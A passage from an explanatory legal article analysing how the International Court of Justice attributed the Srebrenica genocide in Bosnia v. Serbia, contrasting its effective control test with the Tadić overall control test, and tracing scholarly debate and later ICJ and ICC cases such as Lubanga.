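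Bosnia pointed to six "strategic goals" that the Bosnian Serb leadership adopted in May 1992, the first of which was separation from the other two communities. The Court found that these goals represented the joint view of Milošević and the Bosnian Serb president, Radovan Karadžić, but reasoned that the leaders could achieve them by driving people out, without destroying a group. Bosnia also could not rely only on the pattern of atrocities across the country, since a pattern proves the intent to destroy a group only if nothing else could explain it.

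Srebrenica was a Muslim enclave that the United Nations had declared a safe area. The VRS attacked it on 6 July 1995 and captured the town on 11 July. Bosnian Serb forces bused about 25,000 people, most of them women, children and elderly, to territory held by the Bosnian army. They detained the men and killed more than 7,000 of them. The Yugoslavia tribunal had already held that this was genocide, and the Court treated the tribunal's findings of fact as highly persuasive because its judges had heard witnesses under cross-examination. The Court concluded that members of the VRS had committed genocide from about 13 July, and that their intent to do so was not established until 12 or 13 July, after the town had fallen.

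The Court therefore had to decide attribution only for the massacres of July 1995. It did not reach the question of control for the killings and beatings of 1992, including those for which the tribunal had convicted Tadić.

### Organs under the FRY's own law

The Court first asked whether organs of the FRY had carried out the massacres. It found much evidence that the FRY's army had taken part in operations in Bosnia in earlier years, but none that the army had joined in these killings or that the FRY's political leaders had helped plan them. Republika Srpska and the VRS were not organs of the FRY under the FRY's law.

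Bosnia replied that the VRS's officers had never really left the FRY's army. It said that an office in Belgrade, the 30th Personnel Centre, had handled pay, promotions and pensions for about 1,800 of them since 1993, and that Belgrade went on paying salaries until 2002. Serbia answered that the VRS had around 14,000 officers and that the Centre had given it only limited help. The two sides also disagreed about General Ratko Mladić, the VRS commander. Belgrade had processed his promotion to colonel general in June 1994, which Serbia described as an administrative check on a decision Republika Srpska had already made.

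The Court found no evidence that Mladić or the other officers were members of the FRY's army under FRY law. It was not satisfied that the Centre handled Mladić's affairs, and even if it had, the Court would not have treated him as an organ of the FRY for that reason alone. The president of Republika Srpska appointed these officers, and they answered to its political leaders. Without evidence to the contrary, the Court presumed that their orders also came from Republika Srpska.

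The Tadić Appeals Chamber had counted the same kind of payments towards overall control. The two findings are consistent, because paying an army's officers helps finance the army but does not make them officials of the paying state.

The Court then considered the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit whose members were filmed killing six Bosnian Muslim prisoners at Trnovo. Bosnia claimed that a 1991 decree had incorporated the unit into the FRY's forces but did not produce the decree. It produced two intercepted messages that described the unit as part of Serbia's interior ministry. Serbia identified the senders as police officials of Republika Srpska, and the Court noted that neither message was addressed to Belgrade. The Court could not conclude that the Scorpions were a Serbian organ in mid-1995. It added that a state is not responsible for the acts of an organ it has lent to another authority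 while the organ is acting for that authority.

Bosnia also cited a statement that the government in Belgrade made in June 2005, after a television channel there showed the film. The ministers condemned the crimes at Srebrenica and blamed "an undemocratic regime of terror and death". The Court regarded the statement as a political declaration and not an admission of responsibility, especially since the same government was denying responsibility in the lawsuit.

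### Complete dependence

A group that is not a state organ in law can still be one in fact. The Court took its test for this from its 1986 judgment, in which it had asked whether the contras depended completely on the United States. If a group depends completely on a state, all its acts count as the state's. Like the Tadić Chamber, the Court wanted to stop states from hiding behind groups whose independence was fictitious, but it said it would treat a group as a state organ on this basis only in exceptional cases.

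The International Court of Justice now described dependence and effective control as completely separate questions. This was close to Judge McDonald's reading of the 1986 judgment, a reading the Appeals Chamber had rejected. The Court's requirement of complete dependence, however, was probably stricter than what she had in mind.

There was substantial evidence that the VRS depended on Belgrade. Bosnia claimed that Belgrade had met up to 90 per cent of the VRS's material needs. General Sir Richard Dannatt, a British officer called by Bosnia as an expert, cited figures that Mladić had given the Bosnian Serb assembly in April 1995, which showed that the VRS had inherited 42.2 per cent of its infantry ammunition from the JNA and received another 47 per cent from the FRY's army. A former prime minister of Republika Srpska, testifying for Serbia, said that the VRS had several suppliers and had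 mainly paid for what it received. The Court found that Belgrade had given considerable military and financial support, and that withdrawing it would have greatly limited the Bosnian Serbs' options.

The Court nevertheless held that neither Republika Srpska nor the VRS was a mere instrument of the FRY in July 1995. The VRS could not have conducted its most important operations without Belgrade's help, but the Court did not consider this total dependence. Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders had differed over strategy, which the Court took as evidence that those leaders had a "qualified, but real, margin of independence". On this approach, an army that would probably lose the war without its sponsor is not the sponsor's organ if its leaders can make and keep to some important decisions of their own.

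The Court found nothing to show that the Scorpions depended completely on the FRY either. When asked who controlled the paramilitary groups that came from Serbia, Dannatt said they would have been under Mladić's command.

### Instructions or effective control

Bosnia's remaining argument was that the killers had acted on the FRY's instructions or under its direction or control, as described in Article 8 of the ILC Articles. The Court held that Article 8 reflects customary international law and interpreted it in light of the 1986 judgment. Bosnia had to show that the FRY gave instructions or exercised effective control "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred", but not that the VRS depended on the FRY in general.

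The Court looked at several accounts of Belgrade's role:

- The UN Secretary-General's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica did not establish that Milošević was directly involved in the massacre. It described a meeting near Belgrade on 14 July, at which he told Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, that he did not control the matter. Mladić arrived during the meeting and agreed to most of Bildt's demands about Srebrenica.
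- The Netherlands Institute for War Documentation published a study in 2002. Its researchers concluded that Belgrade had known of the planned attack, and they recorded that two Western intelligence services thought the July operations were coordinated with Belgrade. They found no evidence that Yugoslav soldiers or security agents had helped prepare the executions, and they attributed the decision to the VRS's General Staff.
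- In *Balkan Battlegrounds*, also published in 2002, the US Central Intelligence Agency said that the FRY's army or Serbia's state security service may have contributed some forces to the battle for Srebrenica. It found no similar evidence about the massacres.

Bosnia also relied on testimony by Lord Owen and General Wesley Clark at Milošević's trial, but the Court thought the testimony concerned Milošević's influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did not establish control. It concluded that members of the VRS Main Staff had decided to kill the men without instructions from the FRY or effective control by it. It reached the same conclusion about the killings by the Scorpions, which may not have been part of the genocide.

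Much depends on what counts as the operation. The Dutch and American studies both distinguished the attack on the enclave from the executions that followed, and nearly all the evidence of Yugoslav involvement concerned the attack. The Court's test refers to operations "in the course of which" the crimes occur, so Bosnia could argue that the killings happened in the course of the campaign to capture Srebrenica. But the VRS decided on the killings after it had taken the town, and the Court asked who was behind that decision. Even if the whole campaign counts as the operation, coordinating an attack with an ally falls short of controlling it.

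Bosnia argued that because genocide can consist of many acts spread over time and territory, the Court should ask whether the FRY had effective control over the perpetrators' operations as a whole. The Court refused, holding that the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule, and the Genocide Convention contains none. This keeps the law uniform, but it makes genocide harder to attribute than a single atrocity, because a claimant has to connect more operations to the state.

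### The reply to Tadić

Bosnia asked the Court to apply overall control instead. The Court said it had carefully considered the Appeals Chamber's reasoning but could not accept it.

The Court's first objection was that the Chamber had ruled on state responsibility, which a criminal court trying individuals did not need to decide. The Court attached the "utmost importance" to the tribunal's findings on the events of the war and the guilt of the accused, but not to its views on general questions of international law outside its field. Judge Shahabuddeen had made a similar point in 1999. The objection gives the Chamber's view on state responsibility less weight, but it does not show that the view was wrong.

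The Court then accepted that overall control "may well be" suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but it took no position because it did not need to settle the question to decide Bosnia's case. In effect, it did not challenge the legal basis of Tadić's convictions and objected only to the wider use of the test.

This was possible because the Court rejected paragraph 104 of the Tadić judgment, where the Chamber had insisted on a single test for classifying conflicts and for state responsibility. The Court saw no logical need for one. Classifying a conflict means asking how far a state is involved in a war on another state's territory, while state responsibility depends on whether the state must answer for a specific act committed during that war. The amount and type of involvement required can differ without inconsistency. A government that helps to plan a militia's campaign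 may well have made the war international, but that does not mean the government carried out every killing by the militia.

The Court's main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and that overall control stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". On the Court's account, a state is responsible for a militia's crime under Article 8 only if its own officials gave instructions for the crime or controlled the action in which it took place. Overall control requires only a link between the state and the group, so it makes the state responsible even for crimes its officials had forbidden.

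The Tadić Chamber also accepted that states answer only for their own conduct. It disagreed with the Court about when a militia's conduct becomes the state's own, and the principle alone does not settle that question. The Court supported its position with its own settled case law and the ILC Articles, but did not discuss Stephens, Yeager or the other cases that the Chamber had presented as decisive evidence of practice.

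### Complicity and the duty to prevent

Since the genocide was not attributable to Serbia, the Court asked whether Serbia had been an accomplice. It had little doubt that the killers had used resources that came from the FRY's general policy of aid. But an accomplice must at least know that the people it is helping intend to destroy a group. The VRS leaders decided on the killings shortly before carrying them out, mostly between 13 and 16 July, and the claim failed because Bosnia had not conclusively shown that anyone told Belgrade.

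The duty to prevent comes from Article I of the Convention, in which states undertake "to prevent and to punish" genocide. The International Court of Justice described it as a duty of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide as far as possible, but it does not have to succeed. How much this requires depends on the state's capacity to influence the people committing genocide or likely to commit it. That capacity depends on factors including the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with those people. The state must also stay within international law, so the duty does not authorise an invasion.

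A state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. The duty to prevent arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But a state that ignores the risk violates the Convention only if genocide takes place.

Serbia could breach its duty to prevent genocide without being complicit in it, because complicity requires positive help and knowledge that genocide is imminent or under way. A state breaches the duty to prevent if it does nothing when it should have known of the danger.

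Applying this, the Court found that the FRY had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Convention. In April 1993 the Court had ordered it to ensure that groups subject to its "control, direction or influence" did not commit genocide. Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once the VRS had decided to occupy the enclave. Bildt had expressed his concern to Milošević on 14 July, and Clark testified that Milošević later told him that he had warned Mladić "not to do this, but he didn't listen to me". Milošević denied saying this.

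The Court concluded that Serbia's organs had done nothing to prevent the massacres, and that their claim that they were powerless was hard to reconcile with their known influence. It used Clark's account only as evidence that Milošević knew of the danger. If the account is true, Milošević had at least given a warning. The finding is still reasonable, since a government that supplied much of an army's ammunition could do more than warn its commander. However, the Court did not specify what Serbia should have done.

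The Court limited this reasoning to the Genocide Convention. Other treaties, including those on torture and terrorist bombings, also impose duties to prevent, but the content of each duty depends on the treaty's wording. The Court declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent outside such treaties.

### Remedy and votes

Bosnia received no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide. The Court could order compensation only if it was sufficiently certain that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty, and it could not be that certain. A state can therefore breach the duty to prevent genocide without proof that it could have succeeded, but it owes compensation only with such proof. The Court held that a formal declaration of the breach was appropriate satisfaction.

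The Court also found that Serbia had failed to punish genocide. Serbia had a duty to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal from December 1995 at the latest. The tribunal had indicted Mladić for genocide, and there was plenty of evidence that he had spent long periods in Serbia without being arrested. The Court ordered Serbia to transfer him and anyone else accused of genocide to the tribunal. Serbia arrested Mladić in May 2011 and sent him to The Hague.

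| The Court's decision | Votes | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| It has jurisdiction under Article IX | 10–5 | Ranjeva, Shi, Koroma, Skotnikov, Kreća |
| Serbia did not commit genocide | 13–2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |
| Serbia did not conspire to commit or incite genocide | 13–2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |
| Serbia was not complicit in genocide | 11–4 | Al-Khasawneh, Keith, Bennouna, Mahiou |
| Serbia violated the duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica | 12–3 | Tomka, Skotnikov, Kreća |
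| Serbia violated its duties by failing to transfer Mladić | 14–1 | Kreća |
| Serbia violated the Court's orders of 1993 | 13–2 | Skotnikov, Kreća |
| Serbia must punish genocide and transfer the accused | 14–1 | Kreća |
| Declarations are enough, without compensation | 13–2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |

Bosnia appointed Judge Ahmed Mahiou, and Serbia appointed Judge Milenko Kreća. The judges did not vote separately on the effective control test, so the 13–2 majority on genocide does not show how many of them accepted each step of the reasoning.

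### The dissent, and whether overall control would have changed the result

Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh thought that Serbia was involved in the genocide at Srebrenica as either a principal or an accomplice, and he criticised the Court's handling of the evidence. Serbia had submitted records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the Court to obtain full copies, but the Court declined, observing that Bosnia had plenty of other material from the tribunal. According to Morgan-Foster and Savoie, Al-Khasawneh argued that Serbia's refusal to disclose the full records should have shifted the burden of proof or made the Court readier to draw inferences. The majority said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions. A court's response to such a refusal matters more under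 a stricter test of control, because the best evidence of secret instructions is likely to be in the files of the government that gave them.

Al-Khasawneh also objected to the test itself. He argued that the contras and the United States could have achieved their common aims in Nicaragua without war crimes. Where a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes, he thought it was too much to also require proof that the state controlled each operation, because this would let governments carry out criminal policies through others. This argument was difficult for Bosnia to use because the majority had found a joint aim of creating separate Serb territory, but did not accept that this included destroying the Muslim population.

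The overall control test might well have changed the result, though Bosnia would still have had to prove part of it. The Court's finding on Belgrade's military and financial support would satisfy the first half. The second half requires a role in coordinating or planning the VRS's general military activity in July 1995, and the Court made no finding on that. The intelligence assessments in the Dutch study are evidence of such a role, though the disagreements over strategy count against it. If Bosnia had proved that role, the massacres would have been attributable to Serbia even though Belgrade had not ordered or known of them. The Court would then have had to decide whether the VRS commanders' intent to destroy the group also counted as Serbia's.

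The two courts' factual findings are compatible because they concern different periods. The Appeals Chamber found that the FRY had overall control of the VRS throughout 1992. The Court was describing July 1995. By then Belgrade had closed its border with Republika Srpska in an open dispute with the entity's leaders, and the Court said that the links between the two were still very close but somewhat weaker than before. It did not ask whether the FRY controlled the VRS in 1992, because it had found no genocide in that year.

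### Later cases at the Court

The Court had faced a similar question in Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo (2005). Uganda had trained and supplied the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo, a rebel group led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. The Court found no convincing evidence that Uganda had created the group or controlled how Bemba used its help, so it did not attribute the group's conduct to Uganda and did not need to decide how much control would have been enough. It still held that the support itself violated the bans on intervention and the use of force, which it could do because its jurisdiction, unlike in Bosnia's case, was not limited to one treaty.

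Uganda was also responsible for failing to prevent abuses by other armed groups in Ituri, a district it had occupied. When the Court set reparations in 2022, it required Uganda to show that this failure had not caused particular injuries there. This approach to causation was far more favourable to the claimant than the one the Court took in 2007. The Court awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for all of Uganda's violations.

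The Court did not revisit its test in several later cases involving a state's links to armed groups. In 2015 it dismissed Croatia's genocide case against Serbia for lack of proof of intent, so attribution no longer mattered. In January 2024 it decided Ukraine's claim, under a treaty on the financing of terrorism, about Russian support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. It held that Russia had failed to investigate alleged financing offences, a finding that did not depend on whether the groups' acts were attributable to Russia. Similarly, the Court concluded in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions even if the emissions are not attributable to it.

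A closer parallel to Bosnia's case reached the Court in March 2025, when Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide through its support for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. The Emirates denied the accusation. They had excluded Article IX when they joined the Genocide Convention, and in May 2025 the judges voted nine to seven to remove the case from the Court's list without examining the Emirates' relationship with the group.

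## Which court read the law correctly

The International Court of Justice has not returned to the Tadić judgment since 2007, so scholars have carried on the argument. Marko Milanović, an international lawyer, had already written in 2006 that the Appeals Chamber was "simply wrong" about the law of state responsibility. Antonio Cassese, one of the five judges who decided the Tadić appeal, wrote the fullest defence of the judgment, *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). He replied to Milanović and accused the International Court of Justice of behaving like an oracle, which does not have to give reasons.

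### One test or two in the 1986 judgment

In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained, equipped and organised the contras. It nevertheless held that the contras were not completely dependent on the American government and so did not count as its organ. It also held that general control over the contras did not make the United States responsible for the killings, kidnappings and torture Nicaragua accused them of. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which those acts allegedly took place, but it did not do so.

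Milanović distinguishes two tests here, as Judge McDonald did at Tadić's trial and as Talmon (2009) does in *The Responsibility of Outside Powers for Acts of Secessionist Entities*. The Tadić Appeals Chamber treated them as one.

Cassese instead reads the 1986 judgment as sorting people into two classes. The first was Latin American operatives whom American military or intelligence officers paid and directly instructed, and the Court attributed their acts to the United States. The second was the contras, who kept some independence, and for them the Court required effective control. This reading does not fit the text well. Direct instructions would explain why the operatives' acts were American without any inquiry into dependence, and the Court asked whether the contras themselves were dependent. Milanović and Talmon have the better reading. The Court also adopted it in 2007, although by then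 none of the 1986 judges remained on the bench.

The confusion began before the appeal. Talmon points out that the majority at Tadić's trial had used effective control to decide whether the VRS depended on the FRY.

The Chamber was wrong to complain that the Court had left international law unable to deal with groups whose independence is a sham, because the complete dependence test covers them. But a court can misread a judgment it rejects and still be right about the law, so this misreading does not by itself refute overall control.

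Both the 2007 judgment and the International Law Commission's commentary treat overall control as a rival to effective control under Article 8. Talmon thinks this is a mistake and treats it as a looser substitute for complete dependence. The consequences support his view, since under overall control a state is responsible for all of the group's military conduct, including crimes the state forbade, much as it would be for its own army. This holds even though the group's commanders may choose their own tactics and sometimes defy the state. Talmon thinks the Court's remark about stretching responsibility almost to breaking point applies even more strongly when overall control is compared with complete dependence.

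Other critics have accused the Court of confusing the tests in 2007. Griebel and Plücken argued that it had stopped treating Article 8 as a rule of attribution. Milanović (2009) answered them in *State Responsibility for Acts of Non State Actors*, and Talmon also rejects their reading. That reading is hard to reconcile with the judgment, in which the Court used Article 8 to decide whether the Srebrenica massacres were attributable to Serbia.

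On one point, Cassese reads the 1986 judgment more accurately than his fellow appeal judge Shahabuddeen. Judge Shahabuddeen, who hoped to avoid a conflict between the courts, thought the Court had used a flexible version of effective control to attribute the contras' use of force to the United States. But the Court wrote that the United States was "not responsible for the acts of the contras, but for its own conduct", meaning the arming and training. Cassese adds that Judge Shahabuddeen's reading would make it easier to attribute an illegal use of force, the gravest breach, than a violation of the laws of war. The passage therefore does not show when a militia's fighting can be attributed to its sponsor.

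### Stephens, Yeager, Loizidou and Jorgić

The Appeals Chamber called practice its decisive ground. Milanović replied that the cases it cited do not support overall control. Cassese insists that they do, because the judges in those cases never required proof that the state had given instructions about the specific wrong. He is right about that, but it matters little if the judges had some other reason to attribute the conduct to the state. The Chamber needed a case in which a state was held responsible for the acts of an armed group that it backed in another country.

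In Stephens, the auxiliary was serving the Mexican government on Mexican soil in Mexico's own civil war, so it is not such a case. The claims commission's ruling means that a government cannot deny responsibility for its irregulars just because they lack uniforms. Cassese lists the case among his authorities but does not discuss it.

Yeager also concerned a state's conduct at home. Milanović argues that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal was dealing with private people who perform government functions, whose acts can be attributed to a state without a finding of control. Cassese concedes that parts of the decision are unclear, but replies that the tribunal attributed the Revolutionary Guards' acts to Iran, did not merely blame Iran for failing to prevent them, and in substance found that Iran controlled the Guards. The first two points are correct, but Milanović can accept both. The tribunal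 held against Iran that it had tolerated the Guards' use of governmental authority, which fits Milanović's reading. The International Law Commission's commentary cites Yeager under a different rule, Article 9, which covers people who exercise governmental authority when the official authorities are absent. The case is better evidence for that rule than for any test of control.

Loizidou is closer, because Turkey was acting outside its own territory. Milanović holds that the European Court of Human Rights was deciding jurisdiction, that is, whether Turkey owed duties to people in northern Cyprus. According to Cassese, the judges could not settle that without deciding which state to attribute the violations to. Talmon warns against confusing jurisdiction with attribution but agrees that the general law of responsibility played a part, so Milanović's objection is probably too sweeping.

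Even so, the European Court inferred Turkey's control over the local authorities from its control over the area, and Cassese admits that the Tadić judgment should have been clearer about this. Two of the European Court's judges dissented, unwilling to hold Turkey "responsible for more or less everything that happens in northern Cyprus". James Crawford, who steered the International Law Commission's Articles to completion, placed the case "in the shadowland between issues of attribution and causation". The case gives little guidance about a state that finances a militia abroad and keeps its own troops at home.

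Only Jorgić involved a foreign-backed armed group, the same one as in Tadić, but the Düsseldorf court was classifying a war. Talmon cites two more German judgments that did the same. In Djajić, in 1997, Bavaria's highest court relied on the close organisational, logistical, financial and military ties between the two armies, and in Sokolović the Düsseldorf court followed its own approach again. These judgments are fairly good evidence that something like overall control suits the classification of conflicts, but none of them ruled on what Belgrade was responsible for.

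The four cases therefore do not establish overall control as a rule of state responsibility for foreign armed groups. Cassese also relies on what UN bodies did after 1999. The most useful example concerns the prison at Al-Khiam in southern Lebanon, run by the South Lebanon Army, a militia that Israel supported. The UN's Working Group on Arbitrary Detention concluded that the militia was acting on behalf of the Israeli army. The Working Group drew on an affidavit which recorded that Israel helped to finance the militia's weapons, sometimes trained its soldiers, and sent security officers to meet its interrogators several times a year. The two forces also coordinated their operations, although the affidavit described the militia as having its own judgement in military matters.

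This case involved a foreign-backed armed group, and nobody demanded proof that Israel had ordered particular detentions. But the Working Group was deciding which government to address about the prisoners, and it applied what it called the most recent criteria, which by then included Tadić. Its report shows that the judgment had influence, but not that the Chamber was right to say such a rule already existed.

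The other UN examples are weaker. Cassese says the Secretary-General's 1999 report on East Timor relied on overall control, but according to the passage he quotes, Indonesia's army was involved enough with the militias to make Indonesia responsible "even applying the strict standards of the International Court of Justice". The 2005 inquiry into Darfur dealt with militias fighting for Sudan's government inside Sudan, and Cassese himself chaired it.

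### The evidence for effective control

Cassese makes the same demand of the International Court of Justice. In 1986 the Court announced the effective control test without citing any state practice or other authority. The International Law Commission then adopted the test, and in 2007 the Court cited the Commission and its own earlier judgment as proof that the rule was customary. Cassese objects that this is circular. He argues that if the judges had looked at practice, they would have found support for effective control only where single private individuals act for a state.

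This is a fair description of the 2007 judgment, since the Court did not address the cases the Tadić Chamber cited. The usual reply is that Article 8 of the ILC Articles codifies the Court's rule. Its wording helps the Court because it ties the state's control to the act, not to the group in general. Cassese answers that "instructions" and "direction" are clear enough but "control" is loose. He adds that the Commission cited only the two rival judgments for its formula and left the degree of control to be judged case by case. Article 8's wording therefore gives the Court some support, but the article is not independent evidence of what states do.

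Whether that defeats the Court's position depends on who has the burden of proof. Both courts start from the rule that a state is not responsible for private conduct, and both accept that it is responsible for acts it ordered. They disagree about acts that the state did not order, committed by a militia that it supports and helps to direct. Anyone who says that custom attributes those acts to the state therefore needs practice to show it, and the Chamber's cases fall short. Cassese, by contrast, thinks the Court had to show that practice contradicts overall control. The Court's narrower rule stands only because the broader one is unproven, which is a weaker justification than the Court claimed. The Court also has not cited practice for part of its own test, under which effective control can in theory exist without orders.

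Cassese also relies, as the Chamber did, on the rule that a state answers for officials who disobey orders. He quotes the Spanish government's explanation that there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had received orders. But the rule applies only once someone counts as the state's agent, and the dispute is about when a militia counts as one.

Cassese's defence of the tribunal's authority is stronger. The Court had said that the tribunal went outside its field when it discussed state responsibility. He replies that any international court may decide a question from another body of law if it needs the answer. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes has to interpret national marriage laws, and the International Court of Justice itself applied international criminal law in Bosnia's case. He says a court doing this should follow the specialist case law unless it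 finds that case law unpersuasive and explains why. The Tadić Chamber explained its disagreement at length, so the Court's objection is not enough to refute its reasoning.

The Court has the stronger argument that the test for classifying wars need not also be the test for holding states responsible. Cassese objects that the Court showed only that the tests *may* differ, not that they do. But the Chamber had said that the conditions "must be the same" as a matter of logic, and showing that they could coherently differ is enough to refute that claim.

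### Proxies and the cost of each test

If the cases and texts do not settle the matter, the choice between the tests depends on which result is worse. Cassese argues that effective control is close to useless against modern proxies. Terrorist groups work in small, secretive units and have hidden contacts with the officials who sponsor them, so a claimant would almost never find instructions for a particular attack. Under overall control, a claimant can rely on the wider pattern of money, weapons and joint planning.

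This argument has force, but overall control is still hard to prove. The state must have helped to coordinate or plan the group's operations, and a government that hides its orders will hide its planning meetings too. In the Tadić trial, the majority could not find evidence of such coordination or planning.

Cassese defends the separate test for organised groups on the assumption that a state which pays for such a group and helps plan its campaigns will normally have a say in what it does. The test for individuals has to be strict, because otherwise any criminal could shift the blame to his government by claiming to have worked for it. The assumption about groups is a reasonable inference, but it can be wrong, and under the overall control test the state cannot rebut it, even by proving that it had forbidden the crime.

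The gap that effective control leaves is also narrower than Cassese implies. The ICJ held the United States responsible for arming the contras and Serbia for failing to prevent genocide, although neither state had committed the crimes itself. But such findings depend on the state owing the relevant duty, and Bosnia received no compensation. People who think a sponsor should pay for what its militia did will find that inadequate, while others will think a state should pay only for what it did itself. No treaty or judgment shows either view to be mistaken.

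A looser test also does not always hold more states responsible. Cassese reads a 2007 decision of the European Court of Human Rights about international forces in Kosovo as applying overall control. The applicants complained of deaths from undetonated cluster bombs and of an unlawful detention. The judges found that the United Nations had "ultimate authority and control" over the operations, so the states that had supplied the troops were not responsible. The court cannot hear a claim against the United Nations because it is not a party to the Convention. Talmon, however, regards ultimate authority as a different test from overall control.

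Talmon writes about breakaway regions that survive on an outside power's support. He started from Georgia's 2008 case against Russia over discrimination against ethnic Georgians in South Ossetia and Abkhazia. Three courts had by then created three tests for such regions, and his criticisms of the other two support the International Court of Justice's approach. Under that test, an outside power is responsible for everything the local authorities do only if they depend on it completely. Otherwise it is responsible only for the particular conduct it controlled. Overall control also suits these regions badly because the Tadić Chamber defined it by a state's part in military activity, whereas many complaints against a breakaway government are about housing, policing or schools. If the outside power occupies the territory, it also has its own duties there. Talmon cites a 1930 arbitral award that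 made an occupier responsible for unlawful acts its authorities had "ordered or tolerated". The Court never ruled on Russia's control, because in 2011 it dismissed Georgia's case for lack of jurisdiction.

*In Search of Lost Crime* (Rowe, 2025), a student article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, proposes a compromise in which the International Court of Justice would use overall control in armed conflicts that raise questions of humanitarian law and keep effective control for everything else. Rowe argues that a state cannot instruct every member of a large armed group and does not need to, and that states would be warier of sponsoring such groups if they had to answer for them. Judge Mahiou's 2007 dissent supports Rowe's position. Mahiou would have applied overall control because the FRY's general support had encouraged the Bosnian Serbs to continue ethnic cleansing.

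Rowe asks the Court to adopt overall control as a change in the law, whereas Cassese claimed it was already the law. Rowe's argument therefore does not depend on Stephens or Yeager. He attributes the Court's caution to its dependence on states to bring cases and comply with its judgments. States might resent being held responsible for more, and a temporary criminal tribunal risked less by provoking that resentment.

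His proposal also has problems. He suggests that the Court objected to overall control mainly outside armed conflict, but the Court rejected the test in a case about a massacre committed during a war, and left open only its use for classifying conflicts. On a strict reading, his rule also might not have covered Srebrenica, because Bosnia's case concerned only the Genocide Convention, which is not part of humanitarian law.

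Not all of Rowe's examples need a new test. The unmarked soldiers who appeared in Crimea in 2014 were Russian troops, as Moscow later admitted after first describing them as local self-defence units. Russia was responsible for them as its own organs, so the only difficulty was proving who they were. Rowe also mentions Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, but Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates over that group failed on jurisdiction, so it would have failed under any test of control.

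## The International Criminal Court and the MH17 trial: overall control for classifying conflicts

In 2007 the International Court of Justice accepted that the overall control test might suit the classification of conflicts. Courts that try individuals continued to use it for that purpose but rarely defended the choice. The Yugoslavia tribunal's Appeals Chamber came closest to defending it in 2017, in its last judgment, Prlić, which concerned Croatia's links to the Bosnian Croat army. The Chamber observed that the International Court of Justice had taken no position on whether the test was correct, and then applied it.

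The International Criminal Court adopted the overall control test in its first case, although it works under its own treaty and the Yugoslavia tribunal's decisions do not bind it.

### Lubanga and the militias of Ituri

Thomas Lubanga was president of the Union of Congolese Patriots (UPC), whose armed wing took power in Ituri, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in September 2002. Prosecutors accused him of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The Rome Statute makes this a crime in both international and internal wars, but in separate provisions. The internal-war provision covers recruitment into "armed forces or groups", while the international-war provision refers to "national armed forces", which does not obviously describe a militia. The prosecution charged only the internal-war crime.

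On 29 January 2007 a pre-trial chamber ruled on whether there was enough evidence to try Lubanga. The International Court of Justice gave its judgment in Bosnia's case four weeks later, too late for the pre-trial judges to consider. They used overall control to decide whether any of the militias were fighting on a foreign state's behalf. They found too little evidence that Rwanda had intervened, either with its own troops or through a militia. But they classified the conflict as international from July 2002 until 2 June 2003 because Uganda had been an occupying power in Ituri. Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice, an advocacy group, adds that they relied on Uganda's supply of arms and training and its eventual seizure of Bunia, the district's main town. Lubanga therefore went to trial on both versions of the crime.

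The trial judges in *Lubanga* disagreed with the pre-trial judges about whether the war was international. They asked whether the UPC, Lubanga's armed group, and its main opponents had been "proxies" in a fight between Uganda, Rwanda and the Congolese government. Breitenbücher's *ICC, The Prosecutor v. Lubanga* reprints the main passages of their March 2012 judgment in the teaching casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

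Rwanda had given the UPC uniforms and weapons, some of them dropped by air, and had trained its soldiers on both sides of the border. When Ugandan troops drove the UPC out of Bunia in March 2003, Lubanga and others escaped to Rwanda. One witness said he had been told that the UPC set out to capture Mongbwalu on Rwanda's orders, in return for Rwandan help. The prosecution or defence would need this kind of testimony to prove overall control, since a state that chooses a militia's objectives is helping to plan its campaign. But nobody corroborated it, and the judges found it insufficient.

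Uganda had helped the UPC fight for Bunia in August 2002 and supplied it with weapons and training. The judges heard no evidence that Uganda had any part in planning the UPC's operations, and by March 2003 Uganda and the UPC were fighting each other. Gérard Prunier, an expert witness, said that all three governments fought through proxies but that the Ugandans were "unable to control their agents on the ground". The judges concluded that there was not even a preliminary case that Rwanda or Uganda had overall control of the UPC, so weapons and training from two neighbouring armies did not meet even the looser of the two tests.

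The judges then considered the role of Uganda's own soldiers, who had held Bunia airport for months. They accepted that Uganda's intervention might have started an international war between Uganda and the Congo. But they treated that war as separate from the UPC's war against rival militias, which had remained internal because it was not between two states. They used a court regulation that lets judges change the legal description of the facts, and convicted Lubanga of the internal-war crime the prosecution had originally charged. This approach distinguishes precisely who was fighting whom, but it means different rules can apply to different fighters in the same town at the same time.

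The judges did not claim to decide whether Rwanda or Uganda was responsible for anything the UPC did. The Rome Statute would not have allowed it, since under Article 25 the Statute's rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states. On the choice of test, the judges wrote only that overall control was "the correct approach" and that the pre-trial chamber had adopted it too. They did not discuss the International Court of Justice's ruling in that passage. Scholars criticised the lack of reasons, and some asked whether classifying a conflict depends on attribution at all.

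### Later chambers and the burden of proof

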